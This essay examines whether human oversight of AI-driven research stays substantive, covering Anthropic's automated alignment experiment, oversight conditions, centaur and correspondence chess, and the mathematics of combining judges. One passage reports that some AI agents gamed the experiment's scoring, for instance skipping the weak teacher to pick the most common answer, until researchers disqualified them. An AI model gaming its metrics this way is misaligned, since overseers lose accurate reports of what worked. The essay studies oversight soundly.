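# Does human participation in AI-driven research stay substantive as machines do more of it?

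## What counts as a substantive human part in machine-led research

In machine-led research, AI systems do most of the work, such as writing code, running experiments and drafting conclusions, while people direct, check or approve it. Companies that build AI already do much of their own research this way. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI has taken over a research task. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, people have little or no involvement. Using that scale, the AI company Anthropic says its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude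 now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. The company says Claude collaborated on more than 90% of the research work and ran no part of it fully autonomously.

People still have some part in all of this research, but it is harder to say how much they contribute. "Supervises and approves" can describe a scientist who reads the work, finds the flaw and sends it back, or someone who approves it without reading it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize the use of "human in the loop" to suggest safety with little examination of what the human oversight involves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly argue that having a person oversee AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, doesn't guarantee reliable oversight.

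The worry is strongest in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and how to tell whether they do. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI may soon speed up the development of more capable AI, and that safety work would then fall behind if it depended on slow, scarce human labour. Some researchers therefore want AI to do much of this work. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* says that most frontier AI companies have a stated strategy of automating some of it.

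### The research loop

Research in most fields is a loop. Somebody chooses a question, produces work on it, checks the work, interprets it and decides what to do next, which usually means choosing another question. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides research into four stages (ideas, design, running, analysis), and Epoch AI divides it into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Both lists are meant to track what AI can do. For studying human participation, it helps to make checking a separate stage, because Chan and colleagues expect human involvement to shift toward it as AI takes over the rest.

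Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) shows what people and AI can do at each stage of research. In the experiment, nine copies of Claude worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future AI smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the teaching recovers, from 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher to 1 if it reaches its best possible performance.

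| Stage | What a person can do there | Who did it in the weak-to-strong experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Set the aim | Researchers chose the problem and the score |
| Producing work | Add skill | Agents proposed methods, wrote the code and ran the experiments |
| Checking | Find errors | A server scored each method, and researchers looked for cheating |
| Interpreting | Say what a result means and how far it carries | Agents analysed their own results, and researchers tested whether the best methods worked elsewhere |
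| Deciding what to do next | Continue, change course, release or stop | Agents picked their next experiment, and researchers picked the method to try on a production model |

Interpreting the results mattered because the headline score alone would have made the agents' best method look much better than it did in further tests. The method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks that the agents had not seen, but only 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, they found no statistically significant improvement. They suspect that their trial was too simple, but they also concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they are given.

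### Contribution and oversight

"Participation" can mean marginal contribution or oversight. Marginal contribution is how much better or worse the result is with the person than without. Oversight is whether the person would catch a serious fault and get it corrected. Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research similarly, as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it.

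A person can contribute to a project's output, act as a safeguard, or do both. An auditor adds nothing to what a car maker produces. Without her, the factory would make the same number of cars next year, perhaps a few more, since nobody would have to stop and answer her questions. The firm's investors would still be foolish to do without her. A skilled co-author, by contrast, might improve every page of a scientific paper but be useless as a safeguard against fraud because he never notices that a colleague made up the data.

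The weak-to-strong experiment follows the same pattern as the auditor. Two researchers spent seven days on the most promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents, after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, recovered 97%. By that measure, the people had little skill left to add. But some of the agents gamed the scoring. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the model was supposed to predict whether a program was correct, an agent found that it could run the program against some tests and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, which would otherwise have counted as discoveries about supervision.

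Anthropic's two descriptions of this experiment don't quite match. The original post calls human oversight "essential". A later Anthropic essay, *When AI builds itself*, says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role a human played. That is defensible if "role" means contribution to the score, but it leaves out the people who rejected results obtained by cheating.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner give more direct evidence about skill in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They collected 30 ideas for training models out of faults such as deception and flattery, from 28 researchers who each had at least a year of work in technical AI safety. AI agents began a fresh run from each idea, and the experimenters compared these 30 runs with 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so people added roughly nothing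 by picking the direction, as far as this comparison can measure it.

Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that human ideas don't help, because all the agents had first read the same published literature. The comparison therefore isolates only the effect of who set the direction. People had also chosen or built the benchmarks that defined success. The comparison has no bearing on oversight, since someone who only supplies an idea at the start of a run doesn't check for errors at the end.

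Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to override bad output and leave good output alone, so that human and AI together do better than either would alone. Synergy therefore makes oversight depend on marginal contribution, which is too strict a test for whether the human part is substantive. A reviewer who stops one disastrous release but also holds up twenty sound ones has done the job people wanted an overseer for, even though she may well lower the average quality of what comes out.

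### What an overseer needs

Here, oversight counts as substantive if the person in the role detects serious errors and what happens next changes because of it, and as nominal if the role formally exists but outcomes would be the same without it. Which of these it is depends on what the person is in a position to do. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and derives four conditions someone would need to meet to do that.

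- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that isn't connected to anything is what they call a "pseudo-option", and so is a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
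- Self-control: she can decide on any course open to her and follow it through. Their example of how this fails is a job watching over self-driving vehicles that is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A manager who must both fill posts with the best candidates and police the fairness of the hiring software has a conflict here, and so does a research reviewer whose own project depends on the release.

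On their account, the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. Someone who lacks one of them is therefore both a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame. Gaube and colleagues likewise describe badly designed oversight as giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, while giving everyone else an illusion of control.

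Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough in a given setting. This vagueness limits the conditions, which are more useful for explaining why a particular arrangement fails than for certifying that one works. The example of three reviewers at an imaginary AI company, each responsible for the safety evidence on a new model, illustrates what the conditions can and cannot establish.

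Suppose a reviewer reads everything, understands it and writes an excellent memo, but the release goes ahead whatever the memo says. Her oversight is nominal, however good her judgement is, because she has no causal power. She would have some if the memo went to a board that sometimes delayed releases because of it. An overseer doesn't need the authority to stop a release herself, as long as the people who have that authority take her findings seriously.

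Her colleague can halt any release but can't follow the research. His veto may still be worth something if a worried engineer comes to him privately and explains the problem. Left to himself, though, he lacks epistemic access, meaning that he can't tell sound evidence from unsound. He can approve everything or block releases more or less at random, and neither approach is especially likely to catch serious errors.

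The hardest case to classify is a reviewer who has the authority and expertise but never enough time. The conditions apply to each decision, and she knows only what she has managed to read about it. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as something that undermines epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power too, since nobody can use a chance to override that lasts a split second. If the reviewer gets to one assessment in ten, she provides some oversight of that one and only nominal oversight of the other nine.

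She is probably also the most realistic of the three. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents generate plans, actions and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. More reviewers would help, but *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty in connection with policing. Organisations adopt general-purpose AI to save skilled people's time and attention, but meaningful oversight uses up both, so giving reviewers all the hours they need would cancel part of the saving.

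### Taking the human out

An obvious way to find out what a person's role is worth is to remove the person and see what changes. This removal test works well for measuring marginal contribution, and the comparison of runs with and without a human idea is nearly such a test. Applying it to oversight takes some care.

Testing whether a person's part is substantive by removing them can mislead, because many processes can't run without the person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who acts as a gate, without whom no output appears, from one who acts as a switch, able to redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A required signature is a gate, so removing the signatory halts everything, which makes even a rubber stamp look indispensable. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must approve every decision, and does so without exercising judgement, is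 not an overseer. A fairer test replaces the person with automatic approval and compares the results.

The more serious weakness of a removal test is that it can miss the overseer's role in rare events. An attentive overseer who sees nothing wrong and does nothing hasn't changed any output, but her presence would have changed how a defective one was handled. Baum and Laux count this watchful inaction as a large part of effective oversight, and a removal test can't detect it if nothing goes wrong during the test.

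Anthropic screens every action its research agents take before they carry it out, and in August 2026 the screen blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, KSL reports. No person could do that screening by hand, and a block needn't mean that disaster was near, but the same arithmetic applies to a human safeguard. If blocks fell independently at that rate, someone who switched the screen off and watched 1,000 decisions would have about a 98% chance of seeing no difference. After 47,000 decisions, the chance would still be more than a third. There are far fewer decisions to release a major model, so a good overseer and a useless one could have identical records for years.

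A serious fault that gets through as soon as the overseer leaves is strong evidence that her role was substantive. But if nothing goes wrong after she leaves, she may have been a formality, or there may have been nothing to catch. So "the same outcomes" in the definition of nominal oversight has to include outcomes in cases where something does go wrong, and a practical test has to produce such cases, for instance by planting errors.

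Chess is a good place to start because it avoids most of these difficulties. For some years people played in centaur teams, in which a human and one or more chess engines form one side and the human chooses the moves. Every game has an undisputed result, and there can be thousands of games. One can also let the engine play alone and compare the scores. This makes chess very informative about the human's marginal contribution, especially how it changes as the machine gets stronger.

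We can learn much less about oversight from chess. The rules define the goal, so nobody has to judge whether a checkmate is real, and an engine's mistake shows up in the result within hours and loses at most one game. In alignment research, much of the work is judging whether an apparent success is real. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) stress in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so a mistaken verdict that it is safe may come to light only after release. Even if a human turned out to add nothing to a modern chess engine, we still wouldn't know whether people should check an AI's research, or whether they would notice if it were wrong.

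## How people added strength to chess engines, and how the gain disappeared

A chess engine searches possible continuations to some depth and scores the positions it reaches in pawns (0.00 for an even position, +1.00 if White is about a pawn better off). It then plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer that worked this way, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov tried playing with an engine's help.

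### From León to the freestyle tournaments

In June 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running the engine Fritz 5, and in two of the six games they could also consult a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. A month before, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that his advantage in calculating tactics no longer helped him when both players had a machine to do it.

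Freestyle chess tournaments could show whether humans improved on the engines, unlike the six games between two centaurs, in which no engine played alone. Anyone could enter with any help they liked, so grandmasters with laptops, amateurs with several computers and engines running unattended all played each other. A sponsor from Abu Dhabi paid for the main series, the eight PAL/CSS tournaments, which ran online from 2005 to 2008.

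The first Freestyle chess tournament, in 2005, produced the best-known result in centaur chess. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire playing as ZackS, won it with three home computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, which is club level and up to 1,000 points below the grandmasters in the event. In the final they won 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, also entered, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. Both were eliminated before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

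Kasparov concluded from this that a weak human with a machine and a better process was stronger than a computer alone and, more remarkably, stronger than a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for that conclusion. The 2½–1½ score came from one win and three draws. Cramton and Stephen were also weak only at unaided chess, and it would be fairer to call them experts at playing with engines, a skill that had no rating. In their own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Stephen says he had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of engine games. By move 16 they had more time on the clock than they had started with, while Dobrov had used about six of his 60 minutes. They attributed their success partly to knowing how each engine judged particular kinds of position.

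Machines did better in some of the later tournaments. An entrant using Hydra won the second, and Vasik Rajlich, who had written the engine Rybka, won the third and sixth. In the qualifying stage of the sixth, which drew 112 entrants, a 32-processor machine playing by itself finished first, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who later directed freestyle events, writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that the answer at the time to whether the human helped was "yes, but...". Centaurs did better overall, and their margin was wider in round-robin events, where they could prepare for each opponent, than in open tournaments, where pairings came at short notice.

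Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, studied the quality of the moves rather than the results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Regan analyzed the games with Stockfish 4, a later engine, and ranked the performances by how often the player's move matched Stockfish's choice, by average error per move, and by that error adjusted for how lopsided the position was, since players err more when one side is ahead.

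Whether the human appeared to help depends on the measure. If the human made no difference, about 50 of the top 100 performances would be freestyle, since each side had equal numbers. Ranked by move-matching, 85 of the top 100 were freestyle, including eight of the top ten. On both error measures, freestyle was slightly behind.

Part of the reason is probably that the engines had more time. The best engine-only performances came from a series of test matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas PAL/CSS games started with only 60 to 90 minutes, plus some seconds per move. Match rate and average error also measure different things. A team that usually finds the best move but slips badly once in thirty moves will have a high match rate and still a poor average error, and one would expect such slips from people entering moves by hand in a hurry. Agreement with Stockfish 4 is also not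 the same as playing well. Regan's analysis rarely took more than 20 seconds per move, and the players had much longer, though he argues that it is still sensitive to overall quality.

### What the human did

Nickel lists the ways a person could help an engine. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess in *Average Is Over*, gives an overlapping list in a blog post, *What are humans still good for?* (2013). Nothing on either list requires the person to calculate better than the engine.

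The simplest way people added strength was by managing the engine's time. An engine may spend minutes on an obvious recapture, and an operator can tell it to play at once and save the time for a harder position. But operators also use up time. Nickel points out that an engine playing alone gains 15 seconds with every move it plays from its prepared openings, and that it keeps analysing during its opponent's turn.

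A person could also direct an engine to search a line it would otherwise have dropped. Engines spend little time on moves that look bad early, so they can miss one that loses material first and wins the game later. Jon Edwards, an American who plays correspondence chess, in which a game can last years, describes such a case in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023). He says that in 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move that seems to lose a knight. Engines rejected the move even after days of analysis. But when he set up the position four moves later, after White sacrifices that same bishop, and let them search deeply, their evaluations showed that White was winning. Edwards knew to look there because he had written a book about that sacrifice.

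Comparing engines worked because they make different mistakes. Nickel's example is a 2014 game between two centaurs in which Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could have won by continuing his attack with a queen check. Several engines rated the check as about a draw. Günes trusted those engines and exchanged pieces into an even endgame. His opponent, William Fuller, was running the engine Komodo and noticed how strong the check was in the three and a half minutes Günes took to decide. In later tests on one ordinary computer, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check, and Houdini needed 80 minutes to rate it even slightly better than a draw. With the next few moves entered by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea in about half a minute, so the centaur setup had everything required to win the game.

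An engine often gives several moves nearly the same score. Their order then means little, and Edwards thinks a player would be "daft" to take the top one without further thought. The player can instead choose based on a plan or experience of similar positions. In their win against Dobrov, ZackS even rejected the quiet pawn move that almost every engine preferred on move 23. They played a queen move because it made Dobrov's only sensible plan harder to carry out.

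The last way people added strength was by preparing before the game, when they had days instead of minutes. A centaur could study an opponent's earlier games, or the opening moves that an engine plays from memory, and steer towards a position where the other side was likely to make a mistake.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

Nickel's 2014 report also allows an estimate of how much strength people added. Thirty players played each other once, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, a player could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play by itself. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs and unattended engines had played 96 games against each other.

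| Centaurs playing | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |
| Either colour | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 55.7% |

On the Elo scale of chess strength, a side that takes a share *p* of the points is stronger by 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A score of 55.7% therefore comes to about 40 points, while Cramton and Stephen were some 300 points apart. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% interval for the score of just under 50% to about 62%, or roughly zero to a little over 80 Elo points. The centaurs also had White more often than the engines did. Weighting their scores with White and Black equally gives 54.4%, or about 31 points.

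Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concludes that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting a good opening and almost vanished when they didn't get one. The count alone doesn't establish this, because White won 29 of the 37 decisive games overall. But centaurs won much more often than engines with White (37% of games against 21%) and only slightly more often with Black (10% against 7%), which fits Nickel's reading. It would also fit engines with poor opening preparation defending badly as Black, since the centaurs' games with White were the engines' games with Black. On either explanation, the human's contribution came largely from the opening, where preparation counts most.

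The centaurs' results also depended on which engine they faced. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi used a private engine called Cryptic on powerful machines, and against it the centaurs scored 50%, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. In the other 66 games, most of them against Stockfish, they won 20 and lost nine. Thirty games are too few to prove that the human added nothing against Cryptic, but they suggest that better hardware and software could cancel whatever a person contributed.

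### The turning point

Cowen had suggested a few months earlier that the gain was about to disappear. Drawing on a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts, he described a turning point that came later in slower games. In games of thirty or sixty seconds, humans had added nothing for some time. At 90 minutes a game, the best centaurs had been ahead of engines in about 2008, but some of the enthusiasts thought they had since lost that lead. With a day for each move, people still helped. The 2014 result suggests that those enthusiasts were slightly too early in thinking the lead was gone, though its margin of error is wide enough for them to have been right.

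It makes sense that the human contribution disappeared first in fast games, because every way a person can help takes time. The better the engine is, the longer a person needs to find something it has missed. If time runs out first, the person only causes delay and occasionally makes a mistake. Cowen calls the end point "zero marginal product" and adds that it could be negative.

He also expected the levers to fail at different rates. Strong engines search more efficiently, manage their own time, and can vary their openings to avoid traps. Disagreements between engines may stay useful for longer, but a person has to look deeper to find them and has less to go on when deciding which engine to trust. An operator in the 1990s might have known that one program misjudged blocked positions and another was good at endgames, but near-perfect programs have few such recognisable strengths and weaknesses.

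In 2017 an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, and the best centaur finished third. But Kasparov told Cowen that May that he was confident a centaur with the right operator would still outperform the strongest machine.

Kasparov's claim is about the best operators, so it is hard to refute with tournament averages. But if those operators could still add strength, it should have shown in correspondence chess, where they had the most time.

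### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines, and its standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves. Its world championship goes back to 1950, long before engines were useful. The American correspondence league CCLA has counted the wins and draws in the first 32 finals. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* give the same totals for those two events, and other ICCF reports cover the later finals.

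| World final | Played | Games finished | Decisive | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 63 | 26% |
| 5th | 1965–68 | 132 | 83 | 37% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 62 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 35 | 74% |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 136 | 13 | 90% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 17 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 10 | 93% |
| 34th | since 2024 | about 57 | 0 | 100% |

Hans Berliner won the fifth final with 12 wins and four draws, three points ahead of anyone else. Edwards won the 32nd with two wins and 14 draws, on a tiebreak over three players with the same score.

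Even the count of 17 decisive games in the 32nd final overstates the number of ordinary wins. Steffen Bock lost 13 of them. In *Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator, 2022), the grandmaster Luke McShane says he thinks Bock forfeited nearly all his games, because they stopped abruptly in otherwise satisfactory positions. One of Edwards's two wins was against Bock, and the other came from what both Edwards and McShane call a clerical error, apparently a slip in registering a move. McShane counts exactly one ordinary win in the 120 games that didn't involve Bock. The tournament table in Edwards's magazine article shows four decisive games among those 120, so McShane must be discounting two besides the clerical error, and he doesn't say why. On either count, Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, seems right that technical issues decided the title more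 than skill did.

Edwards wrote about the victory in two different moods. In the magazine article, he insists that his new ideas were "human inspired" and that humanity still has a role. He says strong correspondence players don't leave the choice of moves to engines, because the engines' evaluations are not always clear. But in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) calls the game a "canary in the coal mine" for other professions. He writes there that his wins by out-researching opponents came before the new engines that judge positions with neural networks. The win with the bishop sacrifice dates from that earlier period.

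Edwards's main example from the final is his game against Sergey Osipov. He had a four-part plan to force one of Black's pawns down the board by shuffling his pieces behind a fixed line of pawns. He needed the pawn to advance three times, and the first advance came only on Black's move 71. He believed he could force the second, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which lets the opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

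In an interview (Carter, 2023, *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*), Edwards cites this same game as a demonstration that humans are far better than machines at long-term planning. The game may show that he had a plan the engines lacked, but it doesn't show that the plan was good enough to win. In three of his games with Black, by his own description, the computer "was permitted to find the draw". When the opponent chose a line that led to quick equality, Edwards mostly let the engine play.

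By the 33rd final, players had stopped outplaying one another. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten people share the title, three of them Russian. Edwards had blamed Russia's poor showing in a team event on sanctions that kept powerful computers from Russian players, so perhaps even hardware no longer separates players at this level.

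The federation couldn't find 17 qualified players willing to take part in the 34th final, so the final began with 15. The next *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that 54% of the games had finished by 23 August 2026, "unfortunately all in draws".

### Whether the draws prove that humans add nothing

There are two reasons the correspondence results don't quite show that the human contribution to chess has fallen to zero.

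Chess is probably a draw with correct play, so near-perfect players draw almost regardless of who is better. If a human improved an engine's moves a little, the game would still be a draw. Engine developers have the same difficulty measuring progress, and *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, describes their solution. They start games from openings in which White is already about a pawn ahead, so that a win and a draw are about equally likely, and in championship matches each engine plays both sides. One engine can then outscore another even if they would only draw from the normal starting position. A match between centaurs and unattended engines on those terms would properly test Kasparov's claim.

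We could learn from such a match whether people can still improve the moves. But marginal contribution is measured by the result, so a person who improves the moves in an ordinary game without changing its result has contributed nothing to that result. In top-level correspondence chess, there may be no room left to improve results, and so no use for a better player, human or machine.

The other reason is that everyone in a correspondence final is a centaur. A string of draws shows that no player adds much more than the others do, but not what would happen if one of them left the engine to play alone. Edwards calls it a "fantasy" that anyone could draw with him by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges the sceptics to prove it. A Lichess contributor suggests nearly that experiment, letting Stockfish think for three minutes on each move and confirming that it draws every game, but knows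 nobody "who could be bothered" to do it. The removal test would be simple enough to run here, and we would learn more about the human's part from it than from another 136 draws.

Some recent games suggest that a person can make the result worse. Another contributor discusses a loss in a correspondence qualifier in which one side played a move that set it back the equivalent of six pawns. Even a weak engine finds the right move there immediately, so the contributor concludes that a human overruled the machine. But the player might equally have entered the wrong move by mistake, as happened in a game that helped Edwards win his title. Others in the discussion maintain that human guidance is still essential in the opening, and decisive games still happen below the finals. But nobody in the discussion cites a recent game in which the human's idea beat a modern engine's, so the case that humans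 still add strength rests mostly on belief.

### Cyborg periods

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared results in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments to study which human skills mattered (*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*). Once players had engines, traditional chess ability stopped giving them an edge. Skill at working with the engine gave some people a consistent advantage, and it was unrelated or even negatively related to traditional chess ability. This is much better evidence for Kasparov's reading of the 2005 tournament than the tournament itself. It doesn't support his confidence in 2017, because a skill can decide which centaur wins without making any centaur better than an engine alone.

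By then the hopeful lesson had spread beyond chess. In 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, was talking about "centaur warfighting". Kasparov's account of the contest between people and machines is less encouraging. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's book, Collins quotes him describing thousands of years of human dominance, a few decades of weak competition and "a few years of struggle for supremacy", after which the machines are better for good.

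In *Cyborg periods*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) apply a similar pattern to teams. A field starts in a human period, when people are better than AI. It may then pass through a cyborg period, when people and AI together do better than either alone, and end in an AI period, when adding a person no longer helps. They expect fields to go through this at different times. The writer Gwern Branwen says centaurs lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in the board game Go, after which the human is a liability.

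Branwen's estimate of a decade is about right, counting from the first PAL/CSS tournament to the middle of the 2010s. But the end date depends on the time limit, and for correspondence chess it is several years later. So a field can still be in its cyborg period for slow work after that period has ended for fast work. This seems likely to hold outside chess too, since a person can contribute more to a result with a week to think about it than with ten minutes.

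The usual objection to generalising from chess is that it is a closed game with fixed rules and full information. When a reader raised this, Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess when the lesson was optimistic. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't answer the objection. Players in freestyle tournaments never had to decide what counted as winning, so we can't infer from their results how long people stay useful in work where someone has to decide what counts as success.

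## When adding a weaker judge improves a stronger one

Freestyle chess teams gained from their human members for about a decade, even though the engines were already the stronger players. Researchers call it complementarity when a human and a machine together do better than either would alone. Whether a weaker judge can improve a stronger one depends on how much their mistakes overlap and how much weight the weaker one's judgment gets. The mathematics comes from forecasting, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of that field, credits the basic method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger.

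### The best weight for the human

Suppose a machine and a person each estimate the same quantity, such as how many weeks a project will take, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The machine's errors have a standard deviation of *m*, and the person's have a larger one, *h*. The correlation between their errors is *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. The team's answer is a weighted average, with weight *w* on the person and 1 − *w* on the machine. The variance of the team's error, which is its average squared error, is then

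(1 − w)²m² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·m·h

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (m² − r·m·h) / (m² + h² − 2r·m·h)

The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two estimates, so it is positive unless they always agree. The numerator equals *m*(*m* − *r*·*h*), so the person's estimate should get positive weight only if the correlation *r* is below *m*/*h*.

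Consider a machine whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a person whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. If their errors are independent, the best weighted average of their estimates gives the person a weight of 0.1, which lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.9. If the correlation between their errors is 1/3, the person's best weight is zero. Weighting the two equally raises the variance from 1 to 2.5 even when the errors are independent. The break-even weight is always twice the best weight, so with independent errors, giving the person a weight above 0.2 makes the team less accurate than the machine alone.

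The table holds the person's spread at 3 while the machine improves. The last three columns assume independent errors, which is the most favourable case except for errors that tend to cancel out.

| Machine's error spread | Correlation at which the human stops helping | Best weight on the human | Variance at the best weight, against the machine alone | Variance with equal say, against the machine alone |
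|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −50% | −50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −20% | +25% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | −10% | +150% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | −3% | +825% |

The person is equally good in every row, but as the machine improves, her errors must be more independent of the machine's for her to help at all, and her judgment must get less weight. A team that keeps weighting the two equally will eventually do worse than the machine alone. If their errors are independent, this happens once hers are about 1.7 times as large as the machine's. Independence may also be rare in research, where people and AI models have often learned from the same papers.

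If the correlation is higher than *m*/*h*, the best weight on the human's answer is negative. The human and the machine then share a source of error that affects the human more, so moving the machine's answer away from hers improves it. Her answer is useful as data, but using it this way doesn't give her a say in the decision.

In practice, a team also has to estimate the weights from past results. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the weights adds to the variance of the combined forecast, and that this is why estimated "optimal" weights so often do worse than a plain average. If a person's ideal weight is 0.03, a small error in setting it could easily lose more than the 3% she can add.

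### When overruling the machine helps

A reviewer usually accepts or rejects a result instead of averaging her opinion with the machine's, so overruling helps only if she is right more often than the machine in the cases where she overrules it, and her accuracy in other cases doesn't matter.

Suppose a machine answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A reviewer catches 60% of its errors and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. She fixes 30 answers and spoils 19, so the team makes 39 errors instead of 50. If a better machine gets 990 right, the reviewer, with the same skill, fixes six answers and spoils about 20, so the errors rise from 10 to about 24. To keep helping, she would have to overrule much less often or become much better at telling which answers are wrong.

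This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. If letting a dangerous fault through does 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, a reviewer who is right in only one of ten interventions is still well worth having.

If a reviewer overrules the machine whenever she feels sure, their combined decisions can be less accurate than those either would make alone, even if she judges her own confidence perfectly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that each party is calibrated, meaning that of the things it calls 90% likely, 90% turn out to be true. On yes-or-no questions, any fixed rule for combining such probabilities will in some settings do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule in effect always follows the same party.

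A reviewer's confidence can be accurate on average but wrong in the cases where she and the machine disagree. Suppose she is 90% sure of her answer in each of 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. The machine agrees with her in 85 cases, and both are right every time. She is therefore right in only five of the 15 cases where they disagree, so if she keeps her own answer in those cases, she will be wrong two times out of three.

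The theorem rules out only guarantees, so a rule may still work well in a particular setting. According to Peng and colleagues, a rule can succeed if the judgements are independent or if there is a record of how each party performs given what the other thinks. They also allow one exception, in which a calibrated judge overrules the machine's obvious mistakes and leaves everything else to it. This is safe because a calibrated judge is never wrong when she is completely certain, though real people sometimes are.

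Knowing when to defer is a separate skill, and most judges in one study lacked it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who made bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendation in front of them. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

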